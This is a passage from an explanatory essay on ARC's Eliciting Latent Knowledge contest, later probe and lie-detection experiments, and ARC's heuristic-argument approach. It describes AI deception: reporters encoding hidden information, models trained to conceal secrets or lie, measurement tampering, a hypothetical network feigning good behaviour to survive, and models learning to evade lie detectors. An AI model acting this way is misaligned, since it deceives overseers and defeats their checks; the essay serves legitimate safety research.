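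No prize came near $50,000. ARC had underestimated how similar the proposals would be, and most explored approaches it had also considered. Its rules therefore excluded most entries from the top award, however well developed they were.

### Winning ideas and how ARC broke them

More than half of the prize-winning entries ARC listed proposed **training a reporter that is useful to another AI**. Since the human simulator gives the same answers whenever two videos match, developers might start by rewarding varied answers. But a bad reporter can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the stories a person watching the video would think possible, so its answers vary without meaning anything.

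The prize-winning entries rewarded the reporter for varying its answers in informative ways. A second AI reads the answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, and the reporter gets a higher reward when the guesses improve. The reporter can easily cheat by hiding a code in its phrasing. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so entries vulnerable to it received only an honourable mention. Better entries stripped out the phrasing or allowed only a few possible answers, and also required the answers to be consistent with one another.

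The breaker then needs a reporter that describes a consistent world and hides its code in facts that can't be determined from the video, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can't solve the problem just by refusing to ask about the moon, because wherever tampering is possible, the video leaves many relevant facts open, including whether any tampering occurred. ARC conceded that such a code might be impractical to compute. It gave these entries prizes because breaking them required a substantial extra assumption.

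Marks was the only person ARC credited with **requiring the reporter to be continuous**. Developers could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's state has hardly changed. For example, a robber might put a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond, and then steal it. Putting up the screen takes a second in the first attempt and half as long in each later one. By the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds and happens between two frames, so the camera misses it. The ninth and tenth robberies are nearly identical, and the translator describes them in nearly the same way. The simulator reports a theft in the first nine attempts but reports that the diamond is safe in the tenth.

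However, the predictor may not store similar worlds in similar ways. If it represents the world in something like sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the fact described. The honest translator's answers would then jump too, perhaps more than the simulator's. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation did not obviously help either, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC could not find a definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

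Hilton, Karnofsky, Maria Shakhova and others proposed **limiting how much of the predictor the reporter reads**. This builds on the 2021 report's idea of favouring reporters that can answer before the predictor has worked out the video. There are several ways to impose the limit, and each has its own problem:

- If the reporter chooses what to read for each question, the 2021 report's careful thief still defeats the penalty, because people's beliefs can take fewer values to work out than the truth.
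- If developers fix the places in advance, they have to know where the predictor keeps each kind of fact. A predictor that adds facts to a list as it notices them has no fixed place for the location of the diamond.
- If developers give many reporters random selections of values, they hope that some selections are enough to translate but not to simulate. When the simulator needs far fewer values than the translator, almost any selection that is good enough for the translator will do for the simulator too.

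The proposal closest to optimists' views was to **train a sequence of reporters**. Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas won prizes for versions of it. Developers would build a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and penalise only the complexity of the change from one reporter to the next. For a very simple predictor, translating may be the easiest way to answer questions. After that, updating an honest reporter should require a less complex change than replacing it with a simulator. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers similarly believe a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later update is small.

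ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might follow individual cells at first and then also start following gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Suppose the glider method begins with 1% of the weight in the final forecast. The forecast barely changes, but an honest reporter now needs a new translation for gliders. If a simulator is simpler than that translation, training will use a simulator for the new part, and the simulator will take over as the glider method gains weight. This answers the optimists only if capable networks acquire new methods in this way, with no useful steps in between. ARC argued that such a case was easy to imagine, which is all a breaker has to show, but judging how much to worry also requires knowing how often it happens.

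ARC was least sure of its reply to **compressing the predictor's state**, an idea that won prizes for an anonymous entrant, "P", and for Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer. The entrants wanted to compress the state until it could still be used to answer questions but no longer revealed what the camera would show. In theory, the tightest compression records only what a person would believe, so it copies that person's mistakes. The most obvious way to find it would require listing every possible world. ARC did not know whether a shortcut existed in general, and expected a real compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others.

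### What the contest did for the research

The contest did not solve ELK, since ARC described a counterexample to every family of proposals, but it did produce some tricks and counterexamples that ARC had not seen. The overlap between entries is only weak evidence that entrants had exhausted the obvious approaches. They had all read the same report with the same worked examples, and the rules had pointed them towards the same kind of penalty, so the 197 proposals amounted to far fewer independent attempts.

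The winning ideas also did not visibly set ARC's direction. The next paper on ARC's blog was about formalising the presumption of independence. ARC called this problem central to its approach to ELK, but none of the prize-winning families of proposals addressed it. In June 2023, ARC's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* said that the team had mostly pursued a single approach for about a year.

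People who took part tended to value what they learned more than what they produced. Karnofsky had almost no formal technical education, though he had talked about AI safety with Christiano for years, and he spent 20 to 30 hours on his entries. He did not think his proposals were real progress on alignment, but he now understood the ELK report well enough to "nitpick it". Ben West, a manager at the Center for Effective Altruism, took a week off work and found a strategy that survived the listed counterexamples to similar penalties, but a very similar counterexample broke it. He commented under Karnofsky's post that humanity was not noticeably closer to solving alignment as a result, and that he had learned most of what he would learn within three days. He also came away more optimistic about alignment, partly, he thought, because he had been reading a very pessimistic writer beforehand.

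Karnofsky had warned that the report was extremely dense and that most people would spend over half their time working out the rules. Some participants never understood how ELK fitted into a larger plan for alignment, or what would remain to be done if somebody solved it. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had no time to correct its mistakes.

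### Who it brought in

Hilton is the clearest case of a winner who joined ARC. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* describes him as a researcher there and its executive director, with a doctorate in set theory and earlier work on RLHF at OpenAI. Of the five full-time researchers on ARC's staff page, he is the only one ARC named as a contest winner. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI, so ARC could easily have found Hilton without the contest.

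Marks, who won the largest first-round prize in this contest of pencil-and-paper theory, went into experimental work. According to MATS's *Sam Marks*, he joined the fellowship's summer 2022 cohort, did postdoctoral research on interpretability, and now leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, a company that favours experiments. His team works on honesty and on auditing models. Other winners were already established. SERI (2022), the Stanford group that ran the fellowship's summer programme, advertised Barnes as a mentor within months of her prize. Abram Demski had won an alignment prize years earlier. His winning proposal in this contest was to use the reporter to make imaginary changes to the predictor and check whether its other answers stayed plausible.

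The whole contest cost about as much as a year's salary for a researcher in the middle of ARC's pay range. That was a cheap way to recruit Hilton if the contest was the reason he joined. If ARC would have hired him anyway, the main argument for the spending is its effect on people like Marks, though the prize may have had little influence on their later careers.

### An earlier prize

Christiano had already paid for a similar contest, the AI Alignment Prize, which ran for four rounds from November 2017 to the end of 2018 and accepted work on any part of alignment. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists a total payout of $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

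| Contest | Entries | Prizes | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | about 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| Round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| Round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| ELK contest | 197 | 32, plus 24 mentions | $274,000 |

The ELK contest drew about twice as many entries in six weeks as the earlier contest had in four rounds. An entrant's chance of winning was about the same, roughly one in six, but the average prize was more than twice as large. Larger prizes probably don't fully explain the increase in entries, because round 4 of the earlier contest paid the most and attracted the fewest entries.

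In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the AI Alignment Prize because participation kept falling. In the discussion that followed, several people said the winning entries had looked too polished to compete with, and one complained that the money mostly rewarded work people would have done anyway. An organiser concluded that beginners needed "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes".

The ELK contest suited beginners much better than the earlier prize. ARC set one narrow puzzle with worked examples, answered naive questions, gave feedback on rough outlines, and paid for ideas to which it already had counterexamples. The contest also had more publicity. Karnofsky promoted it in its first week, the rules post drew over a hundred comments, and junior researchers in Berkeley held weekend retreats about ELK. That July the blog Astral Codex Ten published an essay on the problem, *ELK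 And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, though the report might have earned that attention without a contest. ARC's contest also ran only once, and the earlier prize had drawn most of its entries in its first two rounds, while it was still new.

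## What did experimenters do with the ELK problem?

ARC could reject a method if it failed on a single hypothetical predictor. In 2022, other researchers began to measure how real models behave. They needed models that held information without reporting it, and they needed to know the right answers so they could score the results. They usually used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations and outputs a label such as "true" or "false". In ELK's terms, the language model is the predictor and the probe is the reporter.

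### Finding truth by its consistency

Labels written by people favour ARC's human simulator, so one obvious idea was to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS needs no labels and instead uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few features inside a language model other than truth to obey that rule.

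CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. The probe then turns each version into a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no), and training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

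loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term is small only if one probability is near zero. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A probe that swaps true and false has the same loss as one that gets everything right, so Burns and colleagues measured each probe's accuracy with its labels as given and with them swapped, and kept the higher figure.

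They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had already trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot prompting means asking the model a question without worked examples, and here it included a correction for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed a good deal of the information in the activations.

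The test closest to ELK put a series of wrongly answered questions before each real one to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model stayed above 82%. The result was encouraging, but it came from one model and a modest drop in accuracy.

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the loss does not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a cat, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version if the property holds, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero, and no probe for truth can beat that.

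The proof shows that such a probe would be optimal, but not that training would find it, so the researchers ran experiments. They took film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

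This is very close to ARC's human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have the same trouble telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Ghosh (2026) found something similar with truth probes in four families of models, in a small study from November 2026 titled *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models accepted 41% to 89% of the falsehoods people believed at the time, against 3% to 6% normally, and the probes' readings shifted with the answers. Yet removing the directions the probes read reduced the persona's effect on the answers by at most 13%, so the answers hardly depended on what the probes were measuring.

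### Models that are wrong when Bob asks

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built models whose errors the researchers could control. The team included the optimist Nora Belrose, and Open Philanthropy was among the funders. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, the team trained eight language models further on each of twelve datasets separately, which made 96 "quirky" models. These models answer correctly if the name Alice appears in the prompt, but make a systematic mistake if the name is Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob's rule accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

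In the most demanding test, the experimenters trained a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. This mimics ELK, where people can label only the easy cases. Training on Alice's questions alone doesn't determine whether the probe learns what is true or what the model will say, because the two are the same on those questions.

The team scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained on Bob's mistaken labels scored 0.53, and one trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the questions did not also get harder. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when it trained on all the questions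 at once, even though its supposed advantage was that it could use unlabelled questions.

ARC worried that an honest reading of a model's knowledge and a dishonest one could fit the training data equally well. In these models, probes on the middle layers usually gave the honest reading, while probes on later layers sometimes reproduced the model's answers instead. This supports ARC's concession that simple training might work in practice, but the support is limited because the largest model had 12 billion parameters and a single word triggered all the errors.

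Experimenters used the same models to test mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an input if the model's behaviour on it seems to have a different cause than usual. A detector that had seen only Alice's easy questions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Part of that success was probably an accident of the design, because every trusted example contained the name Alice and a detector could do well by noticing a new name.

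Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the work with sixteen names of each kind and tested the detectors on new names. Scores fell on most of the datasets they compared. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best detectors were still perfect for all five kinds of arithmetic, but the average score on each of the other five tasks was between 0.42 and 0.53. Llama had not properly learned Bob's errors on three of those five tasks, but the detectors also did badly on the two where it had. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) estimates how much two inputs depend on the same parameters, which comes closer to comparing reasons than methods that compare activations do.

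### A vault made of code

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, built a benchmark from ARC's diamond example. For *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote short Python programs in which the vault is a list containing a diamond object. A protector and a robber each change the list. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. A robber can replace the diamond with an equally hard rock while other lines of code fake the shine and the printout, so all three measurements look right even though the diamond is gone.

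The training data had 5,000 trusted programs, with no successful tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements were positive and the diamond was there. In another 10%, they were all positive but the diamond was gone. The task was to separate these two groups without labels showing whether the diamond was really there. One technique used failed tampering. If a program fools only two of the three sensors, their disagreement shows that something odd happened. A probe can learn what such cases look like inside the model, then search for the same signs where all three sensors agree.

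Four techniques beat simple baselines on the diamond dataset, although the paper's text and its summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. The other three datasets were harder. One consisted of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that had to make a profit and sometimes deceived the auditors. The failed-tampering probe did best on these but was far from perfect. In another, the model had to tell correct functions from faulty ones that passed all their tests. Roger and colleagues thought only this dataset was close to a problem developers would soon face, and no technique made much progress on it. The model may not have had much knowledge to elicit, since it predicted the test results poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.97 for the diamond measurements.

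### Secrets and lies in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments trained models to conceal something. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), one model gives hints about a secret word it must never say, another obeys a coded instruction without revealing it, and a third acts on the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller model, the auditor, has to guess the secret. Sam Marks, the ELK prize winner, was one of the paper's two main advisers.

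The most effective technique, also one of the crudest, was to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. With this technique and a similar one, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender, but much less often on the secret word. Tools that read activations also helped, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, in which case its activations may contain no trace of the secret. In an earlier draft, activation tools looked unrealistically good on the secret word because the models were trained on little besides the secret. The team fixed this by adding ordinary conversations to the training data.

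It is also hard to be sure that such a model is lying, because it may have learned to recite a denial without believing the fact it denies. In *Did you lie?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked for better evidence of belief. They trained 13 models that mention the hidden fact in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. Some tests used the fact indirectly. For example, a model that believed the user was a woman should choose feminine forms when translating her words into French. Their newer gender models acted on the belief in 78% of such cases. The female version of the model from Cywiński and colleagues had assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

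Cooney and colleagues then compared four lie detectors. The scores below are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
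| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fourth detector, a separate model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. This score overstates its accuracy, since the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They concluded that detectors might still be useful as one auditing tool among several, but were far from good enough to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

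Results since then have been better for the more modest use. *Telling FIBS* (2026) introduced a large dataset for training deception probes. According to a summary by the research group FAR.AI in *SynthDeception* (2026), the probes could catch deception and sabotage in simulated tasks better than leading monitors that see only a model's actions. But probes still generalize poorly. In a lie-detection contest run by EleutherAI, each of five linear probes got the direction wrong, by a statistically significant margin, on at least one dataset unlike its training data.

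A developer can also train the model itself to be honest. In *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, Anthropic researchers used generic honesty training to raise honesty from 27% to 65% across five settings. Models trained to lie could also often identify their own lies when asked separately, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. Using a lie detector as the training signal is riskier. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this can either make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. Models became honest only under certain conditions, including that the detector catches most lies.

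### Does any of this meet ARC's standard?

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they know the right answer, so they can identify bad methods and rank the others. They still can't tell whether the best method would work on a secret that a model acquired by itself. Cooney and colleagues point out that to prove a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers must already have some way of detecting the lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies they can already detect by some means, and the hidden knowledge in ELK might not be detectable by any.

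*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) partly avoids this problem. It uses Chinese models that evade or misstate facts about sensitive political subjects, which the researchers did not train them to do. The researchers still needed to know the facts to mark 90 questions. Nobody has yet tested a method on questions that no person could answer, and it is difficult to see how anyone would score such a test.

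ARC originally asked for a training strategy that produces honest reports no matter how learning shapes the model, and none of these methods meets that standard. Good scores on chosen models could not show that a method meets it, and most of the methods also failed on some of the models or datasets researchers tried.

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The proof formalises ARC's tie between the two reporters. A feedback-based strategy of this kind could still work most of the time, which might satisfy an experimenter but not ARC. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internals, such as probes, but no one has shown that what a probe finds must be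 what the model knows.

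## What are heuristic arguments, and why did ARC turn to them?

Reporters and probes are both meant to extract a model's latent knowledge. In 2022 Christiano and Xu began working on a plan that does not require extracting it. If developers can explain why a model behaves well in training, they can notice when the same behaviour later arises for a different reason, even if they cannot identify that reason. Christiano set out the plan that November in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

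### The same picture for a different reason

In the vault example, developers start with scenes in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there. In the predictor's forecasts for these scenes, millions of pixels form a picture of a diamond, the views from different cameras agree, and the diamond looks the same from one moment to the next. A random computation would almost never produce this pattern, so something about the predictor must explain it.

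One explanation is that training rewarded accurate forecasts, and diamonds do stay put. ARC wanted what it calls a mechanistic explanation, one that accounts for the pattern from the network's weights and the range of scenes, without mentioning training. This should be possible because once training is over, the weights alone determine what the network does with a scene. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that cameras record light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms, and the picture stays the same because the arrangement does.

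Then the AI proposes a plan that nobody understands, and the predictor again forecasts a picture of a diamond. Developers check whether the usual explanation covers the new forecast. Suppose a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture still doesn't change, but now that's because the robber studied the diamond and built a fake that reflects light the same way. Developers reject the plan without having to discover the robber, because the usual explanation no longer accounts for the picture.

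An atom-for-atom replica is a harder case, since the atoms are in the right places both before and after the theft. But the full explanation includes the forces between atoms, which keep the arrangement stable against small disturbances. A theft is a huge disturbance that somebody has engineered to leave the arrangement unchanged. If a robber found an action that left the whole explanation intact, ARC was willing to define that action as not stealing the diamond. Christiano thought the same reasoning would work for cases that matter more, such as whether people are safe, but he did not go through them.

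The general problem is mechanistic anomaly detection. Let f(x) be some number computed from a model's output on input x, such as how strongly it forecasts a safe diamond. On the training inputs, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, developers want to know how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from whatever makes f vary in training, and how much from something new. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. A mechanistic detector should ignore a strange input if the model handles it in the normal way, and flag an ordinary-looking input if the model doesn't.

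Christiano hoped the same tool would catch a deceptive model. He imagined a network whose goal is to maximise paperclips, and which forecasts accurately in training only because it has worked out that it must in order to survive. Once deployed, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviours use the same parts of the network, so a tool that only checks which parts are active might miss the change. But the reason the answers vary has changed from the network's beliefs to its strategy.

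In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), a commenter called Vaniver objected that in the important cases, we usually want something to happen for unusual reasons. Keeping a diamond in place preserves a familiar situation, but a safe new cure for cancer would have to work in some way that the training data did not contain. A detector that flags every new reason would flag the cure too. The method therefore looks better suited to protecting what people already have than to approving inventions.

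ARC was spending about a third of its research on defining "explanation" and another third on how to detect anomalies once it had explanations. The remaining problem was finding the explanations, and Christiano thought there was a good chance that no method could do it.

### Why proof is too strict

A mathematical proof is the obvious model for an explanation of this kind. A short proof that a circuit always outputs 1 identifies the features that make it do so. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, his ARC colleague Eric Neyman, and Xu wanted arguments that would identify such features without the certainty of a proof. A proof must rule out every hidden pattern that could make the claim false, and it is usually very hard to prove that no such pattern exists.

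They give the example of fifteen balls on the left half of a frictionless pool table, moving in random directions. After twenty seconds, the chance that most of them are on the left is almost exactly 50%. Anyone can reach this estimate by treating the balls as independent, and the same reasoning works for a huge number of gas molecules. But a proof for a large enough system would have to rule out every exotic possibility, including that the moving pieces organise themselves into something alive.

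Neural networks raise the same difficulty, as Jacob Hilton explained in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024). A proof about a network must allow for the worst case of every interaction between its parts, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC had supported a project that proved lower limits on the accuracy of a small network trained to find the largest of several numbers. The tightest limit came from checking every possible input, which takes a very long proof. The shortest proof showed only that the network was at least 0% accurate. Proofs between these extremes relied on some understanding of the network, but the shorter they were, the weaker their guarantees became. ARC then estimated the same network's accuracy by replacing the worst cases with best guesses. The estimate came much closer to the true accuracy,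 but it guarantees nothing, and the network was tiny.

Developers normally test a model on a sample of inputs instead of trying to prove anything about it. Christiano and colleagues accepted that a thousand tests can be more convincing than a clever argument, because an argument can overlook a key consideration in a way that testing can't. But sampling is impractical for very rare events. Telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples. Sampling also doesn't show why a model behaves as it does, since an unreadable, scrambled version of a program would give the same results. The anomaly detection plan depends on knowing why, so ARC wanted estimates deduced from a model's structure.

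### Estimating the number of twin primes

ARC chose a rule called the **presumption of independence** for making such estimates. Someone using the rule treats two quantities as unrelated when nobody has found a connection between them, and revises the estimate if one turns up. The mathematician Terence Tao had described the rule in 2012, using twin primes as an example, and the 2022 paper reuses his example.

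Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If x and x + 2 are prime independently of each other, both are prime with probability about 1/ln²N, which gives about N/ln²N pairs below N. When N is a million, that is about 5,200 pairs.

Some corrections are already known. A prime above 2 is odd, so the number two above it is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar adjustments for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on lower the estimate, but together the corrections raise the original estimate by about 32%, to 6,900. Primes are also more common among smaller numbers, so adding up the chances one number at a time gives a higher estimate of about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

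Since N/ln²N grows without limit, the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many twin primes, but nobody has proved this. The closest proven result is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by no more than some fixed number. That number stood at 246 for about twelve years until Julia Stadlmann reduced it to 240 without AI, as theHigherGeometer (2026) recounted on the social network Mathstodon. In September 2026, researchers using AI lowered it to 186. Su Weijie of OpenAI, who announced the 186 result, told Han Yangmei (2026) of *China Science Daily* that the twin prime conjecture was still far from solved. Even with a strong unproved assumption, the known methods only lower the number to 6, where they run into a structural obstacle called the parity barrier.

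The same short argument can also be badly wrong. Applied to pairs of neighbouring numbers, x and x + 1, it again gives infinitely many pairs of primes. But one of any two neighbours is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The estimated probabilities allow for luck, as when a particular stretch of numbers happens to contain no twin primes, but not for somebody later noticing a connection that everyone had missed.

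Fermat's last theorem illustrates both kinds. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If being a sum of two nth powers is unrelated to being an nth power, the chance of a solution is 2.8% for n = 4, 0.14% for n = 5, and 0.005% for all larger values of n combined. Ruling out a few small cases lowers the estimate for n = 4 to 2.3%, noticing that any solution can be multiplied to produce others lowers it further to 1.4%, and two facts about how fourth powers are distributed raise it to 2.2%.

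For n = 3, however, the simple argument gives a solution with probability 1, but no solution exists. The argument leaves out a formula that turns any solution into a larger one. Mathematicians showed that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, then, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because an estimated one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster doesn't include the chance that the analyst missed something like this formula.

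Christiano and colleagues thought cases like n = 3 were unusual. They sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned readers not to take the figure too seriously. They were judging their own arguments and had no formal rules to stop them from finding an equally convincing argument for something false.

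### What a heuristic estimator does

They wanted to supply those rules by defining a new kind of program. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and reports whether the proof is valid. A **heuristic estimator** takes a precisely defined quantity X, such as the average output of a network, and any number of arguments about it, π₁ to πₙ. It returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ), even when there are no arguments. Heuristic arguments, unlike valid proofs, are always open to revision, so the estimator must be able to combine an argument for a high estimate with an argument for a low one.

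The paper asks for six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for any fixed numbers a and b.
- The estimator respects proofs. If somebody can prove that X is at least zero, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above zero, whatever other arguments people add.
- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
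- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it either.
- If none of the arguments connects X with Y, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) × Ẽ(Y). This is the presumption of independence.

The fourth and sixth properties are still partly informal, because "irrelevant" and "connects" have no formal definition here. ARC also left out one attractive property, that every valid argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because even a perfect estimator could not satisfy it. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum starts at 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has moved the estimate further from the truth.

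Somebody could deliberately mislead the estimator by presenting only the arguments that push it the wrong way. Having two opponents take turns presenting arguments does not always help, because sometimes the arguments on one side are individually stronger. This vulnerability matters if the arguments come from an AI that developers don't trust. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem was probably limited to badly behaved quantities, and acknowledged that their whole project would be in doubt if it was not.

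Few people had tried to formalise this sort of reasoning. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) names Tao's 2012 discussion as perhaps the closest earlier work. Agent foundations researchers had studied a related problem. Logical induction, a 2016 theory that Nate Soares of MIRI helped develop, describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. But that reasoner learns from a track record, so the twin prime argument would not change its mind until it had seen enough arguments of that type succeed. ARC wanted instead to write down what makes such an argument good.

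### A circuit with three bits

A small circuit shows what an estimator has to do. Let x1, x2 and x3 be random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Let A be "x1 and x2", which is 1 only when both bits are 1, and let B be "x1 and x3". A is 1 a quarter of the time, and so is B. Under the presumption of independence, the estimated chance that A and B are both 1 is therefore 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16.

The right answer is 1/8, because A and B are both 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. They share the bit x1, so they tend to be 1 together. The covariance of two quantities measures this tendency, as the difference between the average of their product and the product of their averages:

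Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]E[B] = 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a series of methods that track more and more relationships like this one. The simplest, **mean propagation**, goes through a circuit one gate at a time and calculates each gate's average from the averages of its inputs, treating the inputs as unrelated. This gives the wrong answer of 1/16. In a slightly larger circuit from the paper, mean propagation gives 47%, but the correct answer is 25%.

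**Covariance propagation** also keeps a covariance for every pair of values. "And" is the same as multiplication for bits, and when a gate multiplies X by Y the method uses two rules:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Cov(XY, Z) ≈ Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

The covariance of a fair bit with itself is 1/4. By the second rule, the covariance of B with x1 is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the covariance of B with A is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. By the first rule, we add this to the 1/16 from mean propagation and get 1/8. This is the exact answer, found without going through the eight possible inputs.

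The second rule is only approximate in general, because it assumes that three values have no relationship beyond those between pairs. Suppose C is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. Any two of x1, x2 and C are unrelated, so covariance propagation puts the chance that all three are 1 at 1/8. In fact this can never happen. The missing −1/8 is the third cumulant, written κ(X, Y, Z), which is the part of a three-way average that single averages and pairwise covariances leave out:

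E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z)

Averages are first cumulants, covariances are second cumulants, and there are higher ones too. **Cumulant propagation** tracks as many of them as the available compute allows and assumes that the rest are zero. A circuit with 1,000 values has about half a million pairs and 166 million triples, so tracking them all in a large network would be impractical. In this method, an argument is a list of the cumulants worth tracking, so an argument that mentions the shared bit x1 improves the estimate by identifying which cumulants to include.

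In 2022 ARC considered cumulant propagation inadequate, though it later made the method the basis of its estimates for neural networks. The method has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the argument includes a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. If the argument doesn't include the covariance between X and Z, the method sets it to zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative.

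Replacing negative answers with zero would discard everything the calculation had found, and in the simple form of this fix, estimates would no longer be additive. A better fix in this example is to guess that the covariance of X and Z is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since both are closely related to Y. This makes the estimate 0.42. But the same problem arises with higher cumulants, and Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix there that avoided an exponential increase in computing time.

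### Surprise accounting

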